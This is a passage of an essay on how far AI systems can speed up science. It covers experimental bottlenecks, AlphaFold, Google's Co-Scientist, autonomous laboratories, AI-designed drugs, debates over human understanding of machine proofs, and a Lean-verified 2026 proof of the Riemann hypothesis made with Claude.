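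Wolfram also trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. The network did well where the pattern was simple, but where it was complicated, the network was often vaguely right and got the details wrong. It was tiny by present standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what stronger systems could do. Wolfram's main argument rests instead on his claim that most complicated systems are equally sophisticated, which is an unproven hypothesis.

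Even if he is right, researchers don't always have to wait for a system that has no shortcuts to run its course. A computer can often work through the steps faster than nature does, which is how forecasters predict tomorrow's weather. Scientists need experiments on an irreducible system when they don't know its rules well enough, or when simulating it takes longer than watching it. At present both are true of a living cell in full detail. Nobody knows how many useful pockets of reducibility remain in biology, and a very intelligent machine would be the best tool yet for finding them.

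### Ideas that make experiments unnecessary

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that intelligence can also change how many experiments a discovery needs. Amodei imagines new methods that let biologists learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. In the formula, let r be the fraction of the old experimental work that is still necessary:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) × r + p/k)

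If thinking was half the work and becomes 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.98 with the same number of experiments, 3.9 with half as many, and 18 with a tenth as many. The forecast therefore depends much more on how many experiments are still needed (r) than on how fast the machine thinks.

The next part of the cholera story favours this reply. The physician John Snow suspected the water, and he realised that London's water supply already amounted to the experiment he needed. Two companies served neighbouring houses in the same streets, one with water from a dirty part of the Thames and the other with cleaner water from upstream. In 1854 Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses served by the first company and 37 per 10,000 served by the second. He had no more idea than Farr what the microbe was, but he asked a better question, which he could answer without a laboratory.

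Trials on patients are harder to avoid, though better drugs would make some of them smaller. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how the drug's average benefit (d) compares with the normal spread of results between patients (s). Detecting a benefit one-fifth the size of the spread takes about 400 patients in each group, while detecting one as large as the spread takes only 16. For safety, if n patients take a drug without suffering a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in n people will suffer it. To rule out harm to one person in a thousand, they therefore need 3,000 patients, however good the drug is.

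The first Covid vaccines illustrate both rules. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. But the design took so little time because scientists had spent years learning to stabilise the same kind of protein in related viruses, and the trial was quick partly because the vaccine worked so well. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines after about two months.

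He still doubts that machines could fit a century of progress into a single year. He thinks some experiments will always have to be done one after another, because people learn things from them that nobody can deduce. He expects larger gains from running many lines of research at once.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of a machine that replaced experiments. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years with X-rays or electron microscopes. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch when the chain folds.

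In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

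Hassabis has described the prediction of 200 million protein shapes as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is sceptical of this remark. The arithmetic works if each shape would have taken a doctoral student five years, but biology did not advance by a billion years, or even by a hundred. Nobody had asked about most of those shapes, and a biologist who does need one still has to find out what the protein does in a living body. Jones observes that a huge gain on this one task hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much.

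AlphaFold provides no formula for folding and doesn't show the steps by which a protein chain reaches its finished shape. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold often predicts only one. It also could not have replaced laboratory work from the start, because it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had measured over half a century. Few areas of biology have a comparable collection of data. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) calls AlphaFold an advanced instrument because people chose the problem, the design and the goal of the training.

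DeepMind later applied a similar approach to new materials, but it did less to remove the need for experiments. Its GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. According to Djajadikerta, most were variations on known types with one element swapped for another. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, spent 17 days trying to make 58 predicted materials. At that rate it would need about 1,800 years to try all 2.2 million. Its operators reported 41 successes, but other chemists who examined the data concluded that the laboratory had made nothing new, partly because it had misidentified known materials. Predictions had become easy to generate, which moved the backlog to laboratory testing, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

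### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist generates scientific hypotheses. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and several agents built on Google's Gemini model propose ideas, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the winners. Outside laboratories had already tested some of the system's hypotheses when Google announced it in February 2025.

At Stanford, Gary Peltz asked the system for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term damage. It suggested three kinds of drug that affect which genes a cell uses, and two of the three reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Peltz also chose two drugs himself from the published research, and neither worked. The comparison is encouraging but very small. In another test, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia,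 a blood cancer, and some of them stopped leukaemia cells multiplying in the laboratory. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, so this result shows only that the suggestions were worth following up.

The most striking case came from José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had discovered that the DNA makes its own protein shell and attaches it to tails from various viruses, and that each tail fits different bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads, and two days later it ranked the same explanation first. The system had some help, because the group's earlier published work already described how the shells pick up tails from a virus.

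Supporters of both views can cite this result. Co-Scientist took two days to reach an idea that had taken people years, which suggests that thinking had caused much of the delay. But Penadés knew the idea was correct only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Anyone else would have had to start testing a ranked list of plausible suggestions. Such a list eliminates most of the experiments if its top suggestion is usually right, but far fewer if it is right one time in twenty. A handful of successes chosen for an announcement can't show how often it is right.

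In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network to find antibiotics, using about 2,300 molecules whose effect on bacteria the team had measured. The network picked out halicin, originally a candidate diabetes drug, which cured infections in mice. The team then used the network to search more than 100 million other molecules and tested 23 of them. Eight killed bacteria or slowed their growth. No laboratory could have tested all 100 million, so the network made the search possible.

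### Autonomous laboratories and drugs in trials

An autonomous laboratory connects an AI system to robots, so that the AI can choose an experiment, see the result and choose the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a laboratory run largely by GPT-5. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, which is done by mixing the cell's machinery with chemicals in small wells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of a standard fluorescent protein by 40 per cent from the best previous method.

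This supports Amodei's point about running experiments in parallel. Running 36,000 experiments one by one would have taken a very long time, but the system had to wait for results only six times. It produced a better recipe rather than a new idea about how cells work. This approach suits problems where the test is quick, robots can do it and the goal is a single number. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect AI to speed up fields unevenly, depending on how far each field can turn its experiments into services that a program can order.

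Some living things are also quick to test. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used a language model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. That success rate, about one in twenty, was good enough because such a virus can multiply in less than an hour, but it would be far too low for a cancer drug, where each test takes years.

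Rentosertib is one of the furthest-developed drugs for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine made it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In about 18 months, AI software picked out a protein and helped design a molecule to block it. In a trial published in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so the uncertainty ranges for these two results were wide enough to overlap. The company still needs larger and longer trials to show that the drug works.

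Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, has gone further. Takeda, which owns it, reported success in two large late-stage trials in December 2025. But people chose its target, and it went through the same stages of testing as any other drug.

Past improvements in research tools give reason for caution. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and chemists can test far more molecules than they used to. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, as Tomašev and colleagues recall. The industry calls this Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards). About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and cheaper early research has done little to change that. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to half, companies would need to put two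 drugs through trials for each approval instead of ten, a large improvement even if each trial took as long as before. Small trials of a few promising drugs are not yet enough to tell whether this is happening.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, now head of Sony AI, proposed a test for such systems, the Nobel Turing Challenge. It calls for an AI that can make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. According to Scientific American, the machine must work "fully or highly autonomously", which includes choosing the question, planning the experiments and analysing the results. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel chemistry committee, says a prize-winning discovery must be useful, have great impact and open a way to further understanding.

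No machine has met both halves of the challenge, impact and autonomy. AlphaFold had the impact, but people set the problem and built the system to solve it, so its half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper. Adam, a robot built by Ross King, one of the organisers of the challenge, came closer on autonomy. In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had worked out which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, forming and testing the hypotheses by itself. The finding mattered little outside the field. Co-Scientist and the GPT-5 laboratory fall between the two, because people set their goals. The recent results in mathematics don't count, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

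A 2025 study by the Allen Institute for AI suggests why autonomy is hard. It tested 57 agents and found that they could complete individual research tasks about 70 per cent of the time, but whole projects, from the idea to the final report, only about 1 per cent of the time. Most of this gap may come from errors accumulating. If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a project needs 13 steps in a row, the chance of finishing is 0.7¹³, or about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, the chance would be 51 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how modest gains in reliability could let agents finish far more projects, and agents have improved a great deal since the study.

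Forecasts for the challenge vary widely. King is almost certain that machines will become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and is unsure only whether it will take ten years or fifty. Sam Rodriques, head of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects a discovery worthy of the prize by 2030 at the latest, most likely in materials science or in diseases such as Alzheimer's. In these fields, a good idea still has to pass years of testing before anyone can call it a great benefit.

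Winning a Nobel Prize is also a different standard from matching Einstein. His prize, for 1921, was chiefly for explaining how light knocks electrons out of metal, which Robert Millikan had confirmed by experiment. The committee never gave a prize for relativity, partly because its members doubted that the evidence was good enough, even after the eclipse observations. A machine could therefore produce work equal to Einstein's greatest and still not satisfy a Nobel committee until experiments had confirmed it.

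## The case that science is human understanding

Some scientists and philosophers hold that even if a machine invented theories as good as Einstein's and experiments confirmed them all, it wouldn't have taken over science, because the aim of science is understanding that people share. They have argued this most vigorously about mathematics, where machines have recently produced many proofs that people can hardly read.

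### What a proof is for

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a simple account of understanding. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without a calculator that this is wrong, because two odd numbers never have an even product. To understand something, he says, is to make it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. The idea here is that an odd number is one more than an even number, so

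(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1

which is odd whatever a and b are. A calculator gives the right answer, 17,947, but tells you nothing about any other pair.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have usually come with this kind of grasp. For most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them to prove more. A proof also gives readers their own reasons to believe the theorem, since they can in principle check it themselves. It can do all this only if people can understand and share it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has so far not met that standard. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through, according to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*.

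Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually defend them by saying that someone could fill in every step and produce a formal proof that a computer can check. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable one is a rough draft. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine-made formal proofs might lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

Their point about ideas is stronger than their point about checking. McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs from a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 and checked that they were consistent, though he didn't claim to understand any of them. He had to trust Lean but didn't have to take OpenAI's word. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing such a result "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). But mathematicians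 also rely on one another's theorems outside their own specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. A successful check doesn't show why the theorem is true. Buzzard has said that nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main library, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that writing mathematics in Lean makes people understand it better. If so, Lean itself isn't the problem, but people lose that benefit when a machine does the writing for them.

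### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. If this were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that such a map must contain at least one. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists.

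When Haken's son lectured on the proof, mathematicians over about forty reportedly distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the 700 pages of work by hand. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues come to accept a theorem simply because "Simon says" it is true.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubt, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Later events support him. Mathematicians cut the list of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, and a computer has since checked a fully formal version, as Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* (2026) mentions. The check removed any reasonable doubt about the theorem, but it didn't give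 a simple reason why four colours are enough.

In his essay, Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. His briefest answer is a line that Bessis applies to AI in *The fall of the theorem economy*: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while a talk takes an hour and the paper takes hours or days to read. Much of what specialists know is therefore in their heads and conversations rather than in their papers.

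As a young man he proved so many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought it still had open problems, but his papers were hard to read, and he had given people answers when they wanted to understand. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and that field grew.

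The foliations episode, which involved no machines, is good evidence that correct theorems can damage a field if nobody else absorbs the ideas behind them. It also suggests better explanation as a remedy. Thurston assumed that people would do the explaining, but nothing in the episode shows that the explainer has to be human.

### Chess, marathons and watches

The case extends beyond mathematics. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue that usefulness is a good reason to pay for science but a poor account of its meaning. They imagine aliens who land on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People would have plenty of interesting work left, because they would have to learn to talk to the aliens and then learn what they know, which might take generations.

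They offer three comparisons. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play chess than ever, and grandmasters train with programs that can beat them. A Bugatti could cover the marathon distance in about 12 minutes, a tenth of the record time, but spectators don't think less of the runners for that. (The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling machines "superhuman" when they merely outdo people at tasks.) Seiko's 1969 quartz watch kept better time than any mechanical watch, and the Swiss industry survived by making increasingly intricate mechanical ones. Some contain a tourbillon, a device invented in 1795 to offset the effect of gravity on pocket watches, which in a wristwatch serves only to show the watchmaker's skill.

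These examples show that an activity can survive after it stops being useful. But people who follow chess or marathons value the human effort itself, while most people who give money to a cancer laboratory want a cure. Swiss watchmaking also lost about two-thirds of its jobs in the 1970s and 1980s and survived largely as a luxury trade. Science could go the same way, with a few people pursuing it for love or prestige while machines did the work everyone else depended on. Most scientists would then need another job, even if Kempes and Krakauer are right about the meaning of science.

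Discovery also differs from chess because a law of nature needs to be discovered only once. Two people can still play a chess game that is new to everyone, however many games machines have played, but scientists can't be the first to discover a law that a machine has already found. Someone who works out a known law again may enjoy it and understand the law better, as students do, without discovering anything new.

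### Making a machine's proof readable

A machine's proof doesn't have to stay unreadable. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present an algorithm discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of the problems it solves, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had built a body of theory on the assumption that no method could do much better. The new one takes about n<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a million numbers, that reduces the work by a factor of only

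1,000,000<sup>0.0008</sup> ≈ 1.01

and the algorithm has enormous fixed costs as well. Nobody would use it in this form, so nearly all its value lies in what it teaches.

The two computer scientists worked to understand, simplify and strengthen what Claude had found. They left out versions that were slightly faster but much more complicated, and they avoided specialist language so that outsiders could follow. They had tried similar approaches and failed. They can now explain that the algorithm works because it starts from an older formula with an unusual structure, which lets it skip most of the calculations it doesn't need.

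Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, at the price of a smaller gain in speed. The algorithm has to work out a huge number of sums of the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which normally take two multiplications each. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any values of the x's and y's,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

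where Σ means adding up the bracket for j = 1, 2 and 3. This looks wasteful, since the right side needs seven multiplications. But Karingula and Lovett choose the x's and y's so that each of the six products inside the brackets serves k different sums. Only the last product serves a single sum. The average cost is then 1 + 6/k multiplications per sum, or 1.1 when k is 60. A mathematician who has seen this trick could begin to rebuild the proof from it, which is close to what Buzzard means by understanding.

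Machines are already helping to make machine proofs readable. A large group of AI agents helped Karingula and Lovett by searching for simplifications. Some machine proofs are short enough not to need this help. Physics World describes a language model's proof, less than a page long, that solved an Erdős problem people had worked on for 60 years. Longer proofs may be harder to read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares machine proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they are more likely to diverge from the human ones when a proposition needs a more complex proof.

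The mathematician Terence Tao would like his profession to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining the result and finding the right proof of it. People could do much of this work. But M. Levent Doğan asks why a machine that became extremely good at proving theorems should remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), which reports his objection, replies that it doesn't assume machines will remain unable to do so, and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting a result.

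A machine could meet that reasonable request. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a complaint that even experts found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read. Someone then asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it. If a machine can eventually explain any proof more clearly than a professor can, its work will be as intelligible and shareable as De Toffoli and Duede want, and people will learn from the machine.

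Even a perfect explainer would have limits. Logicians have shown that some theorems with short statements have no short proofs, so there may be truths whose proofs are too long for anyone to understand. Nobody knows whether the theorems people care about are among them. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that when people can't understand a machine's proof, she imagines they will try to prove the theorem themselves and may find a new proof that way.

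### The word "proof" and the value of understanding

Suppose mathematicians called the Riemann result a "verified derivation" and kept the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow. The hypothesis would still be true, and so would the many theorems that earlier papers had proved by assuming it. If mathematicians called the result a proof instead, they still wouldn't know why the hypothesis is true. The important part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore the claim that understanding is valuable, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "proof".

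De Toffoli and Duede's argument also doesn't show that machines are less able than people. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has overtaken people in perhaps the most difficult kind of mental work. Someone could agree with him and still accept everything De Toffoli and Duede say about what proofs are for. They have changed the question from what machines can do to what people want from mathematics. That is a good question, but an answer to it can't refute a forecast that machines will outdo Einstein.

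Newton's *Principia* is hard to reconcile with the view that great science requires shared understanding. He reportedly said he made the book difficult on purpose, to keep away people who knew only a little mathematics. According to a Cambridge story, a student who passed him in the street said that there went the man who had written a book that neither he nor anybody else understood. Others took decades to make the theory widely understood. Among them, Leonhard Euler recast mechanics in the language of calculus, and Émilie du Châtelet translated the book into French and explained it. A machine's theory might likewise be as great as Newton's even if people needed fifty years to understand it.

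Newton at least understood his own book, and perhaps a machine could too. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to define understanding in terms that a computer can apply and that don't centre on humans. By Buzzard's standard, a machine that could rebuild a theory from its main idea would understand it. Those who say that science is human understanding must then explain why the understanding should be ours. Huxley answered that understanding is good for the people who have it. I find that convincing, but it is a claim about a good life for people and gives no reason to think machines can't do science.

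The argument that science is human understanding carries least weight in medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and patients were right to take it even though nobody knew how it worked until John Vane explained it in 1971. His explanation was useful because it showed why aspirin can damage the stomach and why small doses help prevent blood clots. But a machine that understood a drug could use its knowledge in the same way, and a patient wouldn't refuse a safe cure just because no doctor could follow the biochemistry.

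People may still need to understand a discovery well enough to decide whether to use it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth in his Vienna hospital when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. Many doctors rejected the finding, partly because he couldn't explain it in terms they accepted. People could also make the opposite mistake and use a discovery they should have rejected. Asimov Press's *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may express their results in concepts that people don't share, which may leave people unable to control those results. This is a practical reason to want explanations, even for someone with no interest in understanding for its own sake.

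### Crumbs from the table

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000) imagines what might remain for human scientists to do. It takes the form of a journal editorial, written 25 years after a human last submitted original research. Gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who pass their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary people get only simplified accounts, and human scientists spend their time interpreting these and taking metahuman devices apart to see how they work. The metahumans are enhanced people rather than machines, and they have left everyone else behind, as Bernal expected.

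Critics in the story compare this work to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europeans. The editorial replies that the comparison would be fairer if humans and metahumans were competing, but they aren't, because there is plenty for everyone. Human scientists in the story do much the same work as those who would study Kempes and Krakauer's aliens. They can still learn, although they have lost any real hope of being first to discover something.

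The editorial also gives a practical reason for human research. It imagines a therapy that would let people raise their intelligence step by step until they matched the metahumans. Metahumans could probably develop it, but they might never think to, since they don't need it. On this argument, people should keep doing science even if greater minds explain everything perfectly, because those minds may not ask the questions that matter to us. The editorial ends by pointing out that the humans who invented the technologies that made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we".

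## Evidence from mathematics

Machines have come closer to matching the greatest human work in mathematics than in any other science. Their most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem then 167 years old. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and announced it in a short letter on 20 November 2026. By his account, Claude did much of the hardest work.

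### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by themselves and 1. Nobody has a simple rule for where the next prime will fall, but on average primes are very regular. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these frequencies gives an estimate of the number of primes below x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is only 38,263 too high.

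The hypothesis implies that the estimate stays about this good however large x gets, because its error can grow only slightly faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. Coin tosses vary by a similar amount. In a trillion tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half a trillion by about half a million. So primes stray from their average by roughly no more than we would expect from chance.

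Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Here s can be a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum converges only when the real part is above 1, but Riemann extended the function to other values and showed how the points where it equals zero are connected to the primes. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which barely affect the count of primes up to x, each zero adds a wave to that count that grows like x<sup>β</sup>, where β is the zero's real part. The real parts of these zeros are symmetric about ½, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. When x is a trillion, x<sup>0.5</sup> is a million but x<sup>0.6</sup> is about 16 million. The errors are therefore smallest if all these zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which is what the hypothesis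 states.

By 2020 computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found all of them where Riemann expected. But this kind of evidence has misled people about primes before. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, is too high at every large number for which anyone has counted the primes exactly, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

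### Stepanov's argument

Mathematicians have proved a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It implies, for example, that the equation y² = x⁵ + x + 1 has about p solutions when two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder after division by a prime p. The number of solutions never differs from p by more than 4√p. The square root appears for much the same reason as in the count of primes. André Weil proved the general result in the 1940s with deep geometry, and in 1969 the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for many equations of this kind.

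Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so there are at most d solutions. He lowered this limit by making each solution a repeated root. For example, (x − 3)² has degree 2, but its only root, 3, counts twice. If every solution counts m times, there are at most d/m of them. Mathematicians can recognise a repeated root by differentiating, because the slope of the polynomial is also zero there. Differentiation has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, which is why nobody had managed to use this method on the primes.

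The new proof, which Alpöge describes as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, replaces repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, each taking the place of one extra repetition of a root. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one very symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Number theorists study such functions because they carry information about primes. Claude suggested using about √x lifts to control the primes up to x. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

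It is easier to see afterwards why √x is the right length. The benefit of the chain grows in proportion to the number of lifts, m, while part of the cost grows as m². If E is the error in the count of primes, and we ignore constants and smaller factors, the trade-off looks roughly like this:

m × E ≤ x + m², so E ≤ x/m + m

When x is a trillion, a chain of a thousand lifts limits the error to about a billion, and a chain of a million, which is √x, limits it to two million. With chains longer than that, the limit rises again.

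*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the argument's three steps in an illustrated guide. The first step uses theta lifts to show that a weighted count of primes can't go too far above its expected value, at least over certain long stretches of numbers. The second rules out zeros to the right of ½, because such a zero would eventually push the count above that limit. The third uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left. The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

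### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

As a student, Alpöge secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might need. In October 2026 he recognised that an argument OpenAI had published was a form of Stepanov's without the repeated roots. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline starts with that argument on 6 October and ends on 16 November, although he and Claude had been working on mathematics together for months.

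Alpöge says he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided the work to the real setting that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof relies on kinds of symmetric function that he admits he has not mastered. He paraphrased Claude's summary for some parts of his timeline, and he warns that these descriptions might make no sense.

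His employer sells Claude, so his praise calls for some caution. But he was also giving up credit for what might otherwise have been the greatest achievement of his life, and admitting that he didn't fully understand it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work at present, because he used a version of Claude that the company hasn't released, as Forshaw (2026) notes in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

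### Seventeen million lines

Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released the one Maier discusses only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He had a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. Its first theorem began by explaining that a number different from ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in 3 and how many end in 7.

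A successful run in Lean can mislead people if the code proves something other than what it appears to prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions to ask about any such code, which Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement. They are whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

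The first question was fairly easy to answer because experts had already written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), long before there was a proof, so nobody could have chosen the wording to suit Alpöge's code. The third question matters because someone could, dishonestly or carelessly, write a file that redefined the zeta function and made the hypothesis trivial. Volunteers therefore put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

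In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the result. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

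Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in three minutes and 15 seconds. Another reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. He also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

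Another attempt at the same problem was harder to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours after posting it that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's readers had to look for mistakes one by one, and even if they had found none, they could not have been sure the proof was correct.

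### Towards a version people can read

Checking the proof took about a day, but explaining it will take much longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them. From a first look, he thought it used the full power of the Langlands program, a large set of connections between number theory and symmetry that mathematicians have been developing since the 1960s.

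Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had rewritten the code in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that the new version proves exactly the same theorems. At 50 lines a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the short version about 1,500. A person could read 1,500 pages, but code that a computer accepts may still explain the argument poorly. Sernau's group also produced a longer version, of about 300,000 lines, that they intended to be easier to read.

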